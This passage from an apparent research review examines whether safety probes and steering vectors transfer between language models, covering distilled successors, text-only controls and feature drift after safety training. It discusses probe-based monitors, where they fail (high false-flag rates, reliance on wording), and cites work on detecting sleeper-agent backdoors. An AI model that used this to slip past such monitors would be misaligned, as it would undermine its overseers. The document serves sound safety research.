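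An orthogonal map, which allows only rotations and reflections when the widths match, usually gave fewer unsafe images than ridge regression but sometimes reduced image quality. With Llama as the source, it cut unsafe images on Z-Image-Turbo to 0.2%, but FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, rose from 32 to 74. Poppi and colleagues gave the transferred vectors the same length whichever map they used, but unlike Sadeghi and Becker, they did not equalize side effects. On Flux1-Schnell, the orthogonal map did slightly better than the target model's own direction on both safety and quality, so stronger steering alone does not explain its advantage there.

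### A study with low overall similarity

A small 2026 forum study measured overall similarity and probe transfer. It compared six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, using 10,000 texts and nine layers per model. Between families, the highest debiased CKA was 0.18 to 0.22. In a permutation test with 500 shuffles, no shuffled score reached the real one (p < 0.002).

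The author then transferred probes from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a map fitted on general text, and tested them on three tasks where chance accuracy is 0.50. Accuracy was 0.71 for recognizing sports news, 0.64 for toxicity and near chance for sentiment. All three tests used the same two layers, so they shared one CKA score, about 0.22. That score was highly significant, but it could not predict which probes would work.

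Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B were much more alike, with a CKA of 0.91 at layer 0 and an average of 0.61 over all layer pairs. The author attributes the 0.91 to the shared tokenizer. At layer 0, the activation depends mostly on the current token, so two inputs with the same token get nearly the same vector within each model. Because the models share a tokenizer, the same pairs of inputs match in both. Even random token vectors would produce some of this similarity. Toxicity accuracy between the two Llama models was 0.74 with the general-text map.

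These numbers call for caution because the author was working alone, was about four weeks into the field, and tested probe transfer on only one pair of models from different families and one pair from the same family. For sports news, a map fitted on the task's own data did no better than chance (0.50), although it should have an advantage. The map has millions of entries, so overfitting might explain this.

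The poor sentiment transfer also conflicts with Sadeghi and Becker's results. They used models several times larger, and full reviews instead of the forum study's single sentences. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so they aren't good evidence that transfer improves with scale.

### Why related models look more universal

The two small Llama models share a tokenizer, and Meta says it made both by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the results on the outputs of larger Llama models. A probe that works on both may therefore be detecting something they inherited from a common ancestor. Such transfer is useful to a developer who updates a model, but it is little evidence that independently trained models learn the same direction.

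In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them to two successors of each model without any map between the models' representations. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on reasoning examples produced with its larger R1 model.

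On XSTest, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and applying them to a successor model changed it by −0.011 to +0.027. The probes transferred even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°. Movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its output, so part of the rotation may not have affected the probes. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. Under distillation, 38 control directions unrelated to safety, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts.

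A monitor can behave differently on another model even if its AUROC is unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a monitor also needs a threshold. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, the same probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of these harmless prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled models.

Safety-related directions can fail to transfer between model families. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Directions for detecting this misbehavior transferred between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they had the same base model, but not between base models.

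Models from different families can also be related. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train its distilled Llama and Qwen models, so a study that compared the two would appear to compare different families, although both had learned from the same teacher's answers. Relatedness may also have slightly affected the image results. Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo both use text encoders from the Qwen family. With ridge regression, the direction from a Qwen language model was the most effective of three sources on those two generators and the least effective on the Flux models, though the differences were small.

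Some successors are too similar to their base models to test whether probes transfer. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so any probe that works on the base model should also work on them.

Researchers should therefore say what their models share, including ancestors, teachers, training data and tokenizers, and report transfer between closely related models separately. Sadeghi and Becker point out that even their twelve transfers aren't independent, because the transfers involve only three models.

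### Separating a safety concept from its vocabulary

Harmful requests usually contain different words from harmless ones, so a probe transferred from one model to another may detect only those words. *False Sense of Security*, a 2026 study cited by Tsatsos, found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

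The most direct control is a text-only classifier, such as one that counts words (a bag-of-words classifier), trained on the same examples as the probe. Tsatsos tried several versions. The best one, which counts short sequences of letters, had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.64, and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. So the probes detect something beyond wording, but how much depends on the test set. Kim and Han's larger comparison across model families had no text-only classifier.

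Test sets with matched wording, such as XSTest, should also match on other surface cues. *Rift* (2026) transferred a deception probe across model families using 48 anchors, then controlled for prompt length. The result held in two of three families and was unresolved in the third, Phi-3.

For steering, a random vector of equal size shows the effect of adding any vector of that size. This control is fairly easy to beat, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions lies mostly where the activations hardly vary. A map fitted on shuffled pairs of texts is a stricter control. It captures which directions the target model uses most, so it tends to produce a vector that affects the target, but it does not capture how those directions correspond to directions in the source.

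*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used a shuffled map in its steering tests, along with a random direction and the target's own vector. It also tested the map only on concepts that shared no word stem with those used to fit it, so a map fitted on "deceive" would not be scored on "deceiver".

The target's own probe or steering vector gives an approximate upper limit, much like a noise ceiling.

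| Control | What it checks | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | whether wording alone explains detection | Tsatsos; Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes* |
| Test set with matched wording | whether detection survives when both classes share alarming words | Tsatsos; Kim and Han, for refusal |
| Random direction | whether any push has the same effect | Kim and Han; Poppi and colleagues; *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* |
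| Map fitted on shuffled pairs | whether the match between the two models' activations matters | *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* |
| Target's own probe | how good a carried probe could be | Sadeghi and Becker; Tsatsos; the forum study |
| Target's own steering vector | how strong a carried vector could be | Sadeghi and Becker; Kim and Han; Poppi and colleagues; *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* |

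Li and colleagues tested probes on new data within four model families, but not on new models. The probes also outperformed a word-based baseline on data from another source. Li and colleagues warn that a probe that detects harmful requests may not predict how the model will respond to them. A model can recognize a dangerous request and either refuse or comply, so monitoring its behavior requires labels for its responses.

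### Base-model features can take on new roles

A direction can remain in a model after safety training but represent something different. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The reconstructions were only 7–8% worse, so the base models' features still described the chat models' activations fairly well.

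However, the features were often active on different tokens in the two models. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat activations differed most. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. They call this change feature drift and argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features instead of creating new ones.

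In a study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, researchers listed the 64 features whose activity increased most on harmful requests, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. The researchers then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and added each approximation to the chat model's activations. The chat model refused harmless requests about half the time with the approximation from its own list, and less than 5% of the time with the one from the base model's list.

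Part of the difference between the lists may come from the prompts. The chat model read each request in its chat format, while the base model read it in a plain format, and the researchers recorded different final tokens. The five shared features are also far more than the average of 0.06 that two random sets of 64 from a dictionary of 65,536 would share. The chat model's 64 features accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.51), so the rest may include new structure that the old dictionary can't describe.

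These findings are compatible with Tsatsos's. A base model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a probe for that distinction can still work after fine-tuning. Safety training then changes how the model responds to harmful requests, and can do so using features that previously responded to other things. Anyone who uses a base-model feature to monitor a chat model should therefore recheck which texts activate it and what changing it does.
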